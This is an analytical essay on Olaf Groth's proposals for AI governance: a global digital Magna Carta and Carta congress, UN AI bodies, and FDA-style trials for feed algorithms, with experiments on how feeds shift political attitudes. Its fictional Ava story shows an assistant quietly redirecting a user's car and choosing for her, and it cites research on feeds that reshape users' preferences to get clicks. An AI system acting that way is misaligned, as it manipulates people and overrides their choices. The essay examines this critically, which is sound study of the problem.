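# Olaf Groth on the Geopolitics and Global Governance of AI

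## Groth's career, books and main ideas

Olaf Groth is a business-school professor and consultant who writes about the economics and world politics of artificial intelligence (AI). He teaches at the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, and runs Cambrian Futures, a firm that advises governments and companies on technology and geopolitics. Since about 2017 he has argued that AI shifts power between people, companies and states, and that existing institutions are poorly suited to handle the shift. He and his co-authors have proposed new ones, including an international charter they call a digital Magna Carta and staged trials for algorithms, modelled on drug testing. He wrote nearly all of this work with others, and outsiders can rarely tell who contributed which idea.

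### Training, business and clients

Groth trained in international relations. His official biography, Cambrian Futures' *Olaf J Groth, PhD*, lists a PhD and a MALD (a master's in law and diplomacy) from the Fletcher School, Tufts University's school of international affairs, with a focus on business, economics and technology. He also has a bachelor's and a master's degree from the Middlebury Institute at Monterey. The biography lists no computer science degree, which may be one reason he wrote his main book on AI with a computer scientist.

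Groth has spent much of his working life in business, including 30 years as an executive and adviser across more than 35 countries, according to the biography. KEZAD Group (2022), which operates industrial zones in Abu Dhabi, named Boeing, Chevron, GE, Qualcomm and Volkswagen among the companies he had worked with. The Org's *Olaf Groth*, an entry in a directory of company staff, lists him as running Cambrian Futures since November 2011 and teaching at Hult International Business School since 2012. Interviewers still introduced him as a Hult professor in 2018 and 2019. He is now a professor of practice at Haas, a title universities give to people with long experience outside academia, and still has an adjunct post at Hult.

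Cambrian Futures studies how technology and geopolitics are developing together and advises clients on how to respond. In April 2022 the American office of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, published a report on the global data economy by Groth, his frequent co-author Tobias Straube and two others. The firm's list of its work, *Commentary on the most urgent emerging tech and geotech news*, also includes under that month a brief that Groth, Straube and the economist Mark Esposito wrote for the office of the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates. The brief covered a stock exchange for data and "symbio-intelligent" jobs, in which people and machines share the work. Groth also sits on Kazakhstan's presidential council on AI, and according to CIO, a trade publication, he served on an innovation policy committee for the Biden-Harris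 campaign.

Groth advises governments on the subjects he writes about in public, and his business interests often align with his arguments. In January 2020, for example, he, Straube and the journalist Dan Zehr published an opinion piece calling for people to have the power to price their own data. The brief on a data exchange followed two years later, and in April 2024 Cambrian Futures announced its fifth patent in data privacy. An argument that is profitable for him can still be sound, but when Groth is enthusiastic about a country's AI strategy, it matters whether he is advising that country.

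### Values, trust and power

The argument behind most of Groth's later work is in *Solomon's Code* (2018), which he wrote with Mark Nitzberg. Nitzberg is executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches how to keep AI systems in line with what people want. He studied AI at MIT, took a doctorate at Harvard and directed computer-vision products at A9, an Amazon company. Zehr, an economics reporter, also worked on the book. A library record lists Zehr as the third author, but the distributor prints author biographies only for Groth and Nitzberg.

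The three interviewed about 100 entrepreneurs, policymakers, academics and media people, Groth said on the Tufts Now podcast *Tell Me More* (2019). He explained that the title refers to King Solomon, who grew rich by making wise decisions and then made some bad ones that cost him, or his son, the kingdom. Groth wants societies to worry about AI before they make bad decisions of their own.

Groth and Nitzberg expect countries to disagree over how to regulate AI, and think they should. They write in their book that the clashes "will coalesce around issues of values, trust and power", as quoted in an unnamed blogger's detailed summary, *Solomon's Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg* (2019).

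Power lies partly with Google, Facebook, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, which hold large amounts of data and money and which Groth and Nitzberg call the digital barons. Groth doubted that elected politicians could check them. In Breaker's *Controlling Our Data Before It Controls Us* (2018), he called the questioning of Mark Zuckerberg by the US Congress and the European Parliament "abysmal". He complained that the legislators did not know an application from the layer of software beneath it, and so could not see where Facebook's power lay. He was more hopeful about market size, arguing that large internet companies have to take notice when one set of data rules covers 500 million Europeans.

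Groth makes a stronger claim about states, the other holders of power. He says data and AI are potentially much more dangerous than nuclear or other physical arms. He told Tufts Now that the same application can serve a hospital or a surveillance agency, that inspectors can trace centrifuges more easily than code, and that a developer can send code to a billion households at the push of a button. These are good reasons to think AI is hard to control, but they do not show that it is more dangerous than physical arms. That also depends on how much damage one use of a weapon does, which Groth does not compare. The difficulty of tracing code is also a problem for his own position, since any international agreement on AI would need some way to check that its members comply.

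Groth and Nitzberg trace Chinese attitudes to privacy and machines partly to Taoist, Confucian and Communist thought, and Japanese ones to the pressures of an ageing population. They also sort countries into nicknamed groups. The United States and China are "Cambrian countries", Russia and western Europe are "castle countries", and Nigeria, Indonesia, India and Barbados are "improv artists", each working on some aspect of AI. Canada, with an idea for an open international network of data, is the "CERN of AI", after the physics laboratory that many countries share. The labels are easy to remember, but the groups are based on different criteria. The United States and China, for example, also appear with Israel among the "knights of the cognitive era", a group for military AI. The groups are more useful for describing countries than for predicting what they will do.

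In 2019 Groth compared China with the United States. He said three Chinese scoring systems closely monitored people's lives and gave them points, on a scale of roughly zero to 800, that determined their privileges. By his count, the authorities had stopped people from taking 11 million train journeys and more than 4.4 million flights. In his own country, he pointed to facial recognition for a California sheriff's department, software that helps courts set bail, and predictive policing in New York. He did not put the two countries "in the same bucket", but he wanted someone to watch the powerful in both. His account of China needs correcting. Officials did most of what he attributes to automated scoring, and the travel bans came mainly from court blacklists of people who had defied judgments. China also did not introduce a single national score in 2020, the date Groth had heard and doubted.

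The book opens with a story about trust, which Groth, Nitzberg and Zehr kept in *The AI Generation*, the later paperback. Ava is 29 and lives in 2034 with a digital assistant that speaks in her ex-boyfriend's voice. A screening program finds that 78 percent of patients with her markers and genes develop cancer within a decade. Her doctor explains that having a child would cut the risk to about 13 percent, hormone therapy would cut it to under 20 percent, and combining either one with replacing her breasts with prosthetics would bring it close to zero. Ava loses her health insurance if she skips her checkups, and the insurer offers rewards if she lets her refrigerator, toilet and mattress send data about her. On the way home the assistant detects her anxiety, calls her mother and redirects the car to their favourite restaurant, and Ava hardly notices that it has chosen for her. Her mother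 gives much the same advice as the machine, but Ava finds it far more believable coming from her.

Asked about the restaurant scene, Groth told Breaker that people should always be able to press a button to learn why a machine decided something for them, and another to opt out. Without such buttons, he said, people lose the agency that defines them. Ava already has an off switch, which she uses at the end of the day, but she cannot refuse the medical program without a penalty, because the insurer sets the terms. The story therefore makes a better case for rules on insurers than for buttons.

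Even so, the authors are optimists. They think the best results will come when people and machines each do what they do well, which they call symbiosis. One of their medical examples is BrainQ, an Israeli company that uses machine learning to find which connections in a damaged brain no longer fire, so that patients might recover the use of a limb. Groth immediately asked who would be able to afford it and what a hacker could do with it. His favourite picture of symbiosis came from the American chess grandmaster Patrick Wolff, who told the authors that a human paired with a computer is like "watching gods play". On the Tufts podcast in 2019, Groth also listed things machines could not do, including planning, strategy and developing theories. AI systems now plan long tasks and prove open mathematical conjectures, so a case for human work that rests on this list is much weaker. His comments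 on teaching and counselling, where people respond to others who share their condition, have held up better.

In a 2018 review, Publishers Weekly called *Solomon's Code* "refreshingly calm" and its analysis nuanced, but found the proposed Magna Carta noble and "perhaps overly idealistic" and the book's downplaying of AI's effect on employment hard to believe. (The distributor's page reprints only the praise.) Groth was more guarded about jobs in interviews than the review suggests. He told Breaker that capital and the "techno-affluent class" would gain and that it remained to be seen whether labour would. At Tufts he predicted an eventual net benefit, but a worrying period before it, because few politicians or executives were spending time on defining new kinds of work. Even Ava has friends in accounting and pharmacy whose careers fell apart. Groth did not say how long the bad period would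 last or how many people it would hurt, however, so his optimism is hard to test.

The blogger admired the book, especially the chapters on geopolitics, which fill about a third of it, but noticed that it had no index and few references. Having so few references is a weakness in a book that draws on a hundred conversations and makes claims about a dozen countries, because readers have little to help them check those claims.

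### *The AI Generation*

Groth's list of books includes *The AI Generation* (2021), and his World Economic Forum profile lists it as one of three books of which he is lead author. It is the paperback of *Solomon's Code*. One bookseller lists *Solomon's Code* by Groth, Nitzberg and Stavridis (2021) under the old title, with the ISBN 9781643133539 and a publication date of 10 August 2021, and describes it as "now The AI Generation". Groth's own biography calls *Solomon's Code* the "hardcover sibling".

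The publisher calls the paperback an updated edition. Simon & Schuster's *James Stavridis* credits the retired American admiral with a foreword, and the hardcover's credits do not mention him. The paperback also has a postscript and an index, the latter of which answers one of the blogger's complaints. The main text looks much the same, with eight chapters, the third still on symbiosis and the fifth still on the race for global influence. The first chapter still places Ava's 2034 "fifteen years" in the future, which is about right for a book published in 2018 but wrong for one published in 2021. Because the two titles make the same argument, citing both does not give a claim separate support.

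### *The Great Remobilization* and FLP-IT

Groth wrote his next book, *The Great Remobilization* (MIT Press, 2023), with the business professors Esposito and Terence Tse, and Zehr was research partner. The book covers much more than AI. Groth, Esposito and Tse argue that the pandemic and other shocks exposed weaknesses in the systems the world economy depends on, and that leaders should take the chance to redesign those systems instead of restoring them. In *The design activists*, an article for the management magazine Dialogue, they name five forces, the "five Cs", that they say will decide the future: Covid, the cognitive economy, cybersecurity, climate change and China.

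Groth uses the term "cognitive economy" for an economy driven by AI, data and chips. He was already talking of a "Cognitive Era" in 2018, by which he meant AI arriving together with blockchain, quantum computing, gene editing and other technologies. By 2023 the idea included a theory that, as Hult International Business School describes it, power and income move towards whoever can best manage "human-to-everything" relationships, roughly the links between people and all the devices, services and organisations around them. The digital barons fit that description well, but almost by definition. The theory can't be tested unless someone can measure how well a company manages those links without looking at how rich and powerful it has become.

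The authors' framework for helping leaders deal with the five Cs is called FLP-IT, short for forces, logic, phenomena, impact and triage. They published a first version in May 2021 as a guide to growth after the pandemic. A user starts with the forces, which people can shape but not stop. The logic is the set of new rules that emerge across a whole economy when the forces collide; the authors' example is the wholesale move to remote work. Phenomena are recurring patterns inside single organisations, such as a mix of online and offline work, and managers can often spot them before the larger logic is clear. The user then considers the impact of all this on a particular country, company or life. Triage means deciding what to keep, what to stop and where to invest, and testing the choice with pilots and experiments.

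The authors' example is a global fashion house they studied during the pandemic, with Covid as the force. Restrictions on labour cut the supply of raw materials, and late materials delayed shipping, which hurt sales in the shops. But the firm had already sped up research on streamlining its design process, and it avoided the worst disruption because 80 percent of its manufacturing was in Europe. The authors use the case only to illustrate the impact step. In triage, the managers would have to decide, for instance, whether to buy more raw materials close to home at a higher price, and which shops to give up to pay for it.

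FLP-IT has some merit as a checklist. It makes managers look at the outside world before their own budget, and it makes them say what they will stop doing, which people tend to skip in strategy meetings. But two teams at the fashion house could work carefully through all five steps and reach opposite plans, and the framework offers no way to judge which is better. The case is not evidence that the method works, because the European factories and the design research were in place before the shock, and the authors do not compare the firm with rivals that planned differently. They concede that the framework is "not a complete guide".

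The choice of forces is equally loose. The five include a disease, a country and a branch of computer security, and it is hard to see what rule would admit those but exclude ageing populations or energy supply. If a sixth force proves decisive, a user can add it to the list, so no event could count against the framework. But people can test claims made with its help, such as the authors' prediction that remote work would outlast the pandemic, although a date and a percentage would make that prediction easier to test.

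Groth might reply that he never meant to predict the future. When the Tufts interviewer asked how he would describe the year 2035 to his students, he said he would tell them to try "backcasting", which means imagining the future you want and then working backwards to the steps that would lead to it. That is a reasonable way to choose a goal. Someone who wants a worldwide charter for AI can use it to work out what would have to happen first. But it can't show whether governments would sign such a charter or keep to it, and for that Groth needs evidence about how governments behave.

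## The digital Magna Carta and a world congress on AI

Groth and his co-authors called for a worldwide charter before they explained who would write it. In *A Magna Carta for Inclusivity and Fairness in the Global AI Economy*, Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito (2017) proposed a charter of rights to guide the development of AI. They adapted the piece from *Solomon's Code*, which was still unfinished, and published it on the Drucker Forum's blog on 30 August. *To live in harmony with AI* (2017), which the World Economic Forum published that September, is nearly the same text. *AI isn't just taking away our privacy* (Nitzberg, Groth and Esposito, 2017), an article for the news site Quartz, uses some of the same material to argue that AI narrows people's choices, but it leaves out the charter.

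The next year, in *Rules for Robots*, Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito proposed a congress to negotiate what they now called a digital Magna Carta. The article, translated from German, appeared in issue 1/2018 of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's journal, International Reports. The journal's editor, Gerhard Wahlers, presented it in his *Editorial* (2018) as a case for "binding rules". The three authors are more cautious and want a charter of rights and values, guidelines on who is accountable for what, and a place to debate both.

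### Why the authors want a charter

The argument starts from the decisions machines now make for people. Software chooses the news they see and sometimes the prices they pay. Scientific Revenue, a start-up near San Francisco, estimated how sensitive each mobile game player was to price, so that developers could charge players different amounts. Other start-ups sold employers software that scored job candidates' behaviour on video.

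Groth and colleagues don't object to all of this. They think the hiring software might find good people with dull CVs, and given the divorce rate, they would even accept some analytical help with choosing a partner. But they worry that a system trained on people's past behavior will keep treating them as if they hadn't changed. Their best example is an animal lover who wants a self-driving car to swerve around animals, even at some risk to the driver. If the driver then has children, those values may change while the data still reflects the old ones.

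That is a good argument against systems that can only watch people. It is weaker against the AI assistants of 2026, because a new parent can tell an assistant what has changed. It still applies to the many feeds, prices and scores that companies base on people's behaviour without asking them.

National laws could deal with much of this, but the authors want a global charter because leading states disagree about values while their technology crosses borders. They write that street cameras in Los Angeles recorded the faces of people who happened to be near crimes, and these bystanders ended up in police databases. They also ask whether Chinese companies will take China's trust scores to the developing countries that receive Chinese aid. But the disagreement about values also makes a charter hard to write, because a text vague enough for both Washington and Beijing to sign might not settle anything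 about cameras or trust scores.

Several groups were already writing principles, including the engineers' association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute with its Asilomar Principles, and the Partnership on AI, whose members included Google, Microsoft, Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union. The authors complain that these efforts were not truly global and lacked the right mix of members. The Partnership brought companies and campaigners together but did not include governments, and the authors note that it was partly trying to get ahead of restrictive laws.

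### The Carta congress

The new institution would have a central team that tracks and analyses AI developments around the world, like a think tank. It would also have an open congress (the Carta congress), where governments, companies, academics and non-governmental organisations would discuss those developments in public and negotiate the charter. People could take part online or in person, which would keep the cost of joining low. The institution could stand alone or belong to the United Nations. Its staff would have to match the companies' own experts, which the authors admit is difficult when internet companies pay salaries of several million dollars a year.

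They give the congress nine questions to start with:

- **Individual freedom:** how to weigh choice and privacy against the needs of society, and whether people who reject AI should have a right to opt out.
- **Public life:** what part AI should play in elections, opinion-forming and education, and how to prevent falsified or discriminatory data.
- **Purpose:** how far policy should limit AI to uses that suit people and nature, and how much social benefit should count in funding and judging AI projects.
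- **Work:** how to combine automation with training for new jobs.
- **The institution itself:** how AI could help the different parties keep talking, and what kind of permanent international body the world needs.

Weapons are missing from the list, which is odd given that Groth considers AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear arms.

Groth and colleagues reject the Bretton Woods institutions, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, as a model. Both give more votes to countries that contribute more money, and the United States alone can block major changes at the Fund. Groth and colleagues argue that such bodies cannot offer cheap, fast participation or give China, India, Russia and Nigeria a real voice. They fear that countries without a voice will set up parallel institutions, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China runs from Beijing. They also fear that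 these countries will sort themselves into clubs while data and software continue to cross borders.

The bank is a poor warning, however, because a rival institution can be open to almost everyone. Britain and Germany were among the bank's founding members, and it has financed projects jointly with the World Bank.

*A New Charter of Rights for the Global AI Revolution*, a shorter version by the same authors for United Nations University, the UN's academic arm, adds a demanding condition. Members would have to recognise that innovation, openness and equity outweigh sovereignty and national interests. Most governments would come to such a congress to defend those interests. China in particular has long insisted on sovereignty over its own internet, and it is hard to see why it would give that up before the talks began.

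### Votes, money and enforcement

The Carta congress would need a voting rule, and the authors do not propose one. If every delegate had a vote, someone would have to decide how many delegates Google could send. If decisions needed consensus, any large state could block them. The authors do not propose a budget either. Fifty experts at two million dollars each would cost 100 million dollars a year, and if technology companies paid, they would be funding the body meant to oversee them. The authors also don't explain what would happen to a member that signed the charter and then ignored it.

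Groth and Nitzberg take enforcement more seriously in their book. According to the blogger's summary, *Solomon's Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg*, they discuss a global institution with "a mutually accepted verification and enforcement capacity". They look for lessons in four earlier arrangements that differ widely in how they secure compliance. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone restricts trade with countries outside it. The Paris Agreement on climate lets each country set its own target, and companies join the UN Global Compact voluntarily.

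Groth and Nitzberg then settle on what they call "new governance", in which an institution earns legitimacy by including many parties and spreading sound norms, and works alongside the UN or the World Trade Organization. This may explain why people would respect the institution, but not what it could do about a government or company that didn't.

The story of 1215 shows why enforcement matters. The authors say King John and the Archbishop of Canterbury brought 25 rebellious barons together to negotiate, but the 25 were the barons who would enforce the agreement. Under clause 61 of Magna Carta, they could seize the king's castles and lands if he broke his word. The rebels also had an army, and had taken London the month before. Even so, Pope Innocent III annulled the charter that August, about ten weeks after John agreed to it, and civil war followed. The authors leave out the army, the enforcement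 clause and the annulment.

The rest of the history supports the authors better. After John died, the men ruling for his young son Henry III reissued the charter in 1216 and 1217 to win support, and Henry issued it again in 1225 in return for a tax. Magna Carta lasted largely because later rulers needed something from their subjects, so it matters what today's powerful would need from a digital version. The authors argue that they would need trust, because without a charter people will not trust AI enough for society to get the full benefit. Since the article appeared, people have taken up AI in enormous numbers without any charter, which suggests that companies can do without that kind of trust for longer than the authors expected.

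### Who is the king?

Groth and colleagues describe the intelligent machine as the "new potentate" whose power needs a check. In *A Magna Carta for the digital age*, Anthony Giddens instead described the big technology companies as the power that needs a check. Giddens, a former director of the London School of Economics, sat on the parliamentary committee that produced the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018), and his charter comes from that report. It has five principles. Developers should build AI for the common good, make it intelligible and fair, and respect privacy. Schools should teach students digital skills and how to think critically about what they find online. And nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

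To achieve these aims, Giddens said, the committee wanted to break up the companies' data monopolies and give people more control over their own data. It backed data trusts, which are bodies for sharing data ethically, and wanted citizens to have representatives in them. It also called for an urgent summit of political leaders to agree on a common ethical framework.

Giddens's choice of the companies as the king works better than casting the machine in that role, because a company can attend a congress and give up some of its power, while a machine can't. Groth and Nitzberg seem partly aware of this. They call the companies digital barons, which would make the companies the rebels who won the charter in 1215, but in the Quartz article they worry about "the companies we let make decisions for us".

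One of their own cases shows why the choice matters. They write that courts in Wisconsin and Florida cannot explain how software rates a defendant's risk, because neural networks are too hard to follow. But COMPAS, the best-known tool in Wisconsin, was opaque because its maker kept the formula as a trade secret. A rule about companies could fix that without any advance in the science. Still, several of their other examples are about police forces and governments, which a charter aimed only at companies would not cover.

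### Talking before making rules

Groth and his co-authors could answer that most of these objections come too early. They expect an agreement only in the medium term, and they leave the design of a permanent institution partly to the congress by asking what kind the world needs. They think countries and companies with different values have to talk before they can agree on rules.

The history of the ozone layer supports them. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to little more than research and sharing information. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. But by then scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica, and a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals and could develop substitutes. No major government wants to phase out AI, and no single measurement of its harm is comparable to the thinning of the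 ozone layer. Dialogue is probably necessary, but it could go on for decades without producing anything like the Montreal Protocol.

### What exists in 2026

The UN now has bodies that do part of what the authors wanted. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to follow up on the Global Digital Compact that member states had adopted the year before. Many people had called for similar bodies, so the resemblance is not evidence that Groth influenced their creation.

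The panel does roughly the job of the central team. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without telling governments what to do. They assess existing research, so the UN does not have to outbid technology companies for a large permanent staff. But because the panel relies on published research, it will learn late what companies know from their unreleased models.

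The Dialogue is the closest match to the Carta congress. Governments meet there with companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. It is only a forum for debate, so its co-chairs summarize the discussion and nobody negotiates a charter of rights. Governments set its terms, which gives companies and civil society groups less standing than they would have under the Carta proposal. The mandate of both bodies leaves out military AI, as do the nine questions.

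In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members over American objections. A forum can continue despite this opposition, but a worldwide charter would achieve little without the country where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based.

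The UN route may matter more to countries without large AI companies of their own. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Utrecht University researchers Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) doubt that a broad compact on digital regulation is attainable, and ask instead for agreement on shared harms and essential standards. They describe European rules as centred on rights, American ones as driven by the market and Chinese ones as based on social control, and fear that Africa and Latin America will live under rules that others wrote. Smaller countries could at least pool their bargaining power in an international body, which is a good reason to have one even if it can't enforce anything.

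Meanwhile the two strongest AI powers have been talking directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its own account, called for AI to stay under human control.

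The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). If Bessent is right, the two countries' most specific agreement is on a subject that the authors left off their agenda. The talks follow the authors' recommendation to hold a dialogue before setting rules, but they include only the two governments, not companies or campaigners.

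### Groth's later view

On the podcast Discovering Academia, recorded after *The Great Remobilization* came out, Groth described a "G2 plus X" world. The G2 are the United States and China, and the X stands for Europe and India, which are large enough to matter but not yet ready to lead. He now expects these four powers to gather clubs of countries around particular issues, such as climate, trade or migration. He still thinks more global integration would be better but doesn't expect it for at least ten years. He partly blames leaders who let elites take most of the gains from globalisation, and thinks governments will have to share those gains more widely before people support integration again.

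In October 2025 Groth discussed the future of AI governance in an interview with UC Berkeley, which his firm, Cambrian Futures, lists as *Olaf Discusses AI's Potential, Pitfalls, Policy, and Promise with UC Berkeley*. In a March 2026 comment to the news service MLex, which the firm reproduces, he called India a "third pole" in the AI economy, with the global South behind it.

The Carta congress proposed in 2018 was supposed to prevent clubs from forming. Groth has not withdrawn the proposal, but his forecast means that a worldwide charter is unlikely before the mid-2030s. Clubs may be a better route to one, because they can have the leverage that the congress lacks. Groth's example is Europe's charge on carbon-intensive imports, which, like Europe's data rules, works because the European market is large. A group of countries with a large enough market could likewise require compliance with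 its AI rules as a condition of access, and others could join later. The burden would fall on countries outside the group. Nigeria could be among them, since it is not one of the four powers, although the authors wanted it to take part in 2018.

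## Drug-style trials for algorithms

Groth's other large proposal needs only a national agency rather than a Carta congress. In August 2019 he, Nitzberg and Stuart Russell published *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* in Wired. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist who founded the centre Nitzberg runs and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The three want a public body to examine the algorithms behind social media feeds before companies release them to billions of people, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires trials of a new drug. The lawyer Andrew Tutt had already made the comparison in his 2017 paper *An FDA for Algorithms*. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, a survey of such proposals, also quotes him.

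### How a feed could change its users

Groth and his co-authors blame growing political radicalism partly on bots that amplify targeted messages and partly on feeds that use reinforcement learning, according to *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a summary from CHAI, Nitzberg's own centre. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that earn a reward, which in a feed is often a click.

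Russell explains the danger in his book *Human Compatible*. A feed can get clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so a feed might push users towards extremes without anyone intending it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quotes the passage and calls the claim bold and surprising.

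A hypothetical example shows when this could happen. Suppose a viewer clicks on 10 percent of cooking videos and 6 percent of angry political clips, but the rate for political clips rises to 30 percent after the viewer has been shown 20 of them. Over 200 videos, cooking gets about 20 clicks. Politics gets about 55, one from the first 20 clips and 54 from the other 180. A program rewarded only for the next click will show cooking videos, but one rewarded for a month of clicks would be rewarded more for turning the viewer into a partisan.

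Ordinary software tests would not catch this. A unit test checks one piece of code, such as whether a timer counts 90 seconds of viewing as 90. An integration test checks that the pieces work together, such as whether a blocked video stays blocked when the ranking program fetches more videos from the database. The feed in the example passes both because its code works as designed and the change happens in the viewer. Companies also compare versions of a feed on live users, but if they count only clicks, they will choose the version that changes people's tastes.

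A Berkeley team that included Russell later found that some recommender systems try to shift users' preferences, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. The team used simulated users, so the study showed that this can happen, but not how often it does. The team also proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that keep users' tastes closer to how they would have developed anyway.

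### What happened to real users

The best evidence that a feed changes political opinions comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users in the summer of 2023 to an algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The experiment lasted seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from about 20 to 25 percent. It also made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

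Switching the algorithm off did not change these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Only 24 percent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which users have to actively choose, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

The finding supports the claim that feeds can change minds and that the change can last. It supports the rest of Russell's theory less well, because opinions moved in one direction rather than towards both extremes, and neither party loyalty nor hostility towards the other party changed. A feed could produce the same results simply by carrying more conservative posts.

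Other researchers have reduced hostility by changing the ranking themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which Science published in 2025, used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week during the 2024 campaign. When they moved posts expressing partisan hatred or antidemocratic views down the feed, people's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. When they added more such posts, feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. But hateful posts did not get more engagement than milder political ones, which is awkward for the theory that chasing clicks favours the most extreme material. (Political posts as a whole did get more than other posts.)

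The largest of these experiments came from Nitzberg's centre and many partners. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. One ranking added news from a balanced set of outlets, and another promoted posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value. Together the five reduced an index of partisan hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations, and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on empathy with the other side or on support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.32 more on X.

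These effects are small, but a small effect on a billion people can matter, and feeds influence politics enough to be worth testing. These experiments do not establish Russell's theory of predictable extremists, but the case for testing doesn't depend on it.

### One change, from simulation to release

Groth, Nitzberg and Russell want the new body to combine the legal authority of the FDA with the technical skill of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names. Psychologists and sociologists would sit on it alongside programmers and economists. Trigger points would determine which algorithms it reviews and how strictly, just as the FDA treats prescription drugs more strictly than nutritional supplements. An algorithm that needed the full review would go through a simulation of its effects on society and then a trial on a small group of users before its full release.

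Suppose a video app with 100 million users ranks videos by how likely the user is to click on them next, and its engineers want to rank them by minutes watched over the next month instead. The agency would order a full review because the change gives the program a different goal and affects every user. A new font would not trigger a review. The app and the thresholds for review are invented for this example.

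In the simulation, the company models its viewers on a year of real data and runs both feeds for six simulated months. The direct effect is the change in minutes watched. Second-order effects are changes in viewers' habits, such as how much of their viewing goes to a single topic. Third-order effects are other people's reactions, such as creators making angrier videos because those now attract viewers, and newspapers copying them. The agency stops the change if the average share of viewing that goes to a viewer's top topic rises from 30 percent to more than 40 percent, or if small, arbitrary adjustments to the model reverse the result.

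If the feed passes, 35,000 adult volunteers use the app for six months, half of them with the new feed. Surveys before and after measure their sleep and their feelings towards political opponents. The agency also checks whether a simple program has become better at predicting what each person will watch next, which directly tests Russell's theory. It stops the trial if, compared with the other group, the new-feed group's hostility rises by 1.5 degrees more or the predictions about what its members will watch improve much faster.

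The group is that big because the likely effects are small. A simple trial needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. For the effect of 0.03 that Stray and colleagues found, that is about 17,400 people. A good survey beforehand reduces the number, but a trial with 500 people in each group would reliably detect only effects at least about six times as large.

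At full release, the company switches one region at a time to the new feed. The agency monitors what creators produce and what users complain about, and can order the company to restore the old feed.

The FDA also controls how drugs are tested. Before testing a drug on people, a manufacturer has to submit its study design and animal data and get approval from an ethics board, as AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment* explains. Internet companies experiment on their users with far less scrutiny. In 2012, Facebook researchers changed the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 people's feeds without asking them individually. Requiring companies to get permission for such experiments would be useful even if the rest of the scheme were never adopted.

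### Simulating a society

The simulation is the weakest stage. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) is a good recent attempt. They fitted a model with six adjustable parameters to the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, treating what people see separately from what they retweet. In 54 months out of 55, the model described the next month better than assuming that nothing would change. The exception was March 2020, when Covid arrived. They then simulated a switch to a chronological feed. The switch made the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlap more in every run, and in 86 percent of runs even when only a tenth of users got the new feed.

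But users in this model can't start retweeting an account that they did not retweet the month before. Gauthier and colleagues attributed the lasting effect of X's algorithm to the new accounts people followed, so a regulator who relied on the Italian model would have missed that effect. The model also takes the politicians' and outlets' posts as given, so it can't show the third-order effects that Groth and his co-authors want to see.

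Researchers can build richer simulations by having language models play the users, but these are harder to trust. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed the field and found that many studies checked only whether the simulated behaviour looked believable. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or defect. Changing only the layout of an agent's character description moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in one model, while the same change moved it by 1 point in another.

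The FDA uses simulated patients to help judge medical products, but researchers know much more about how a heart responds to a drug than about how a newspaper responds to a feed. For now, simulation results could reasonably justify sending a bad design back to the engineers, but they should not count as evidence that a design is safe.

### Software that changes after approval

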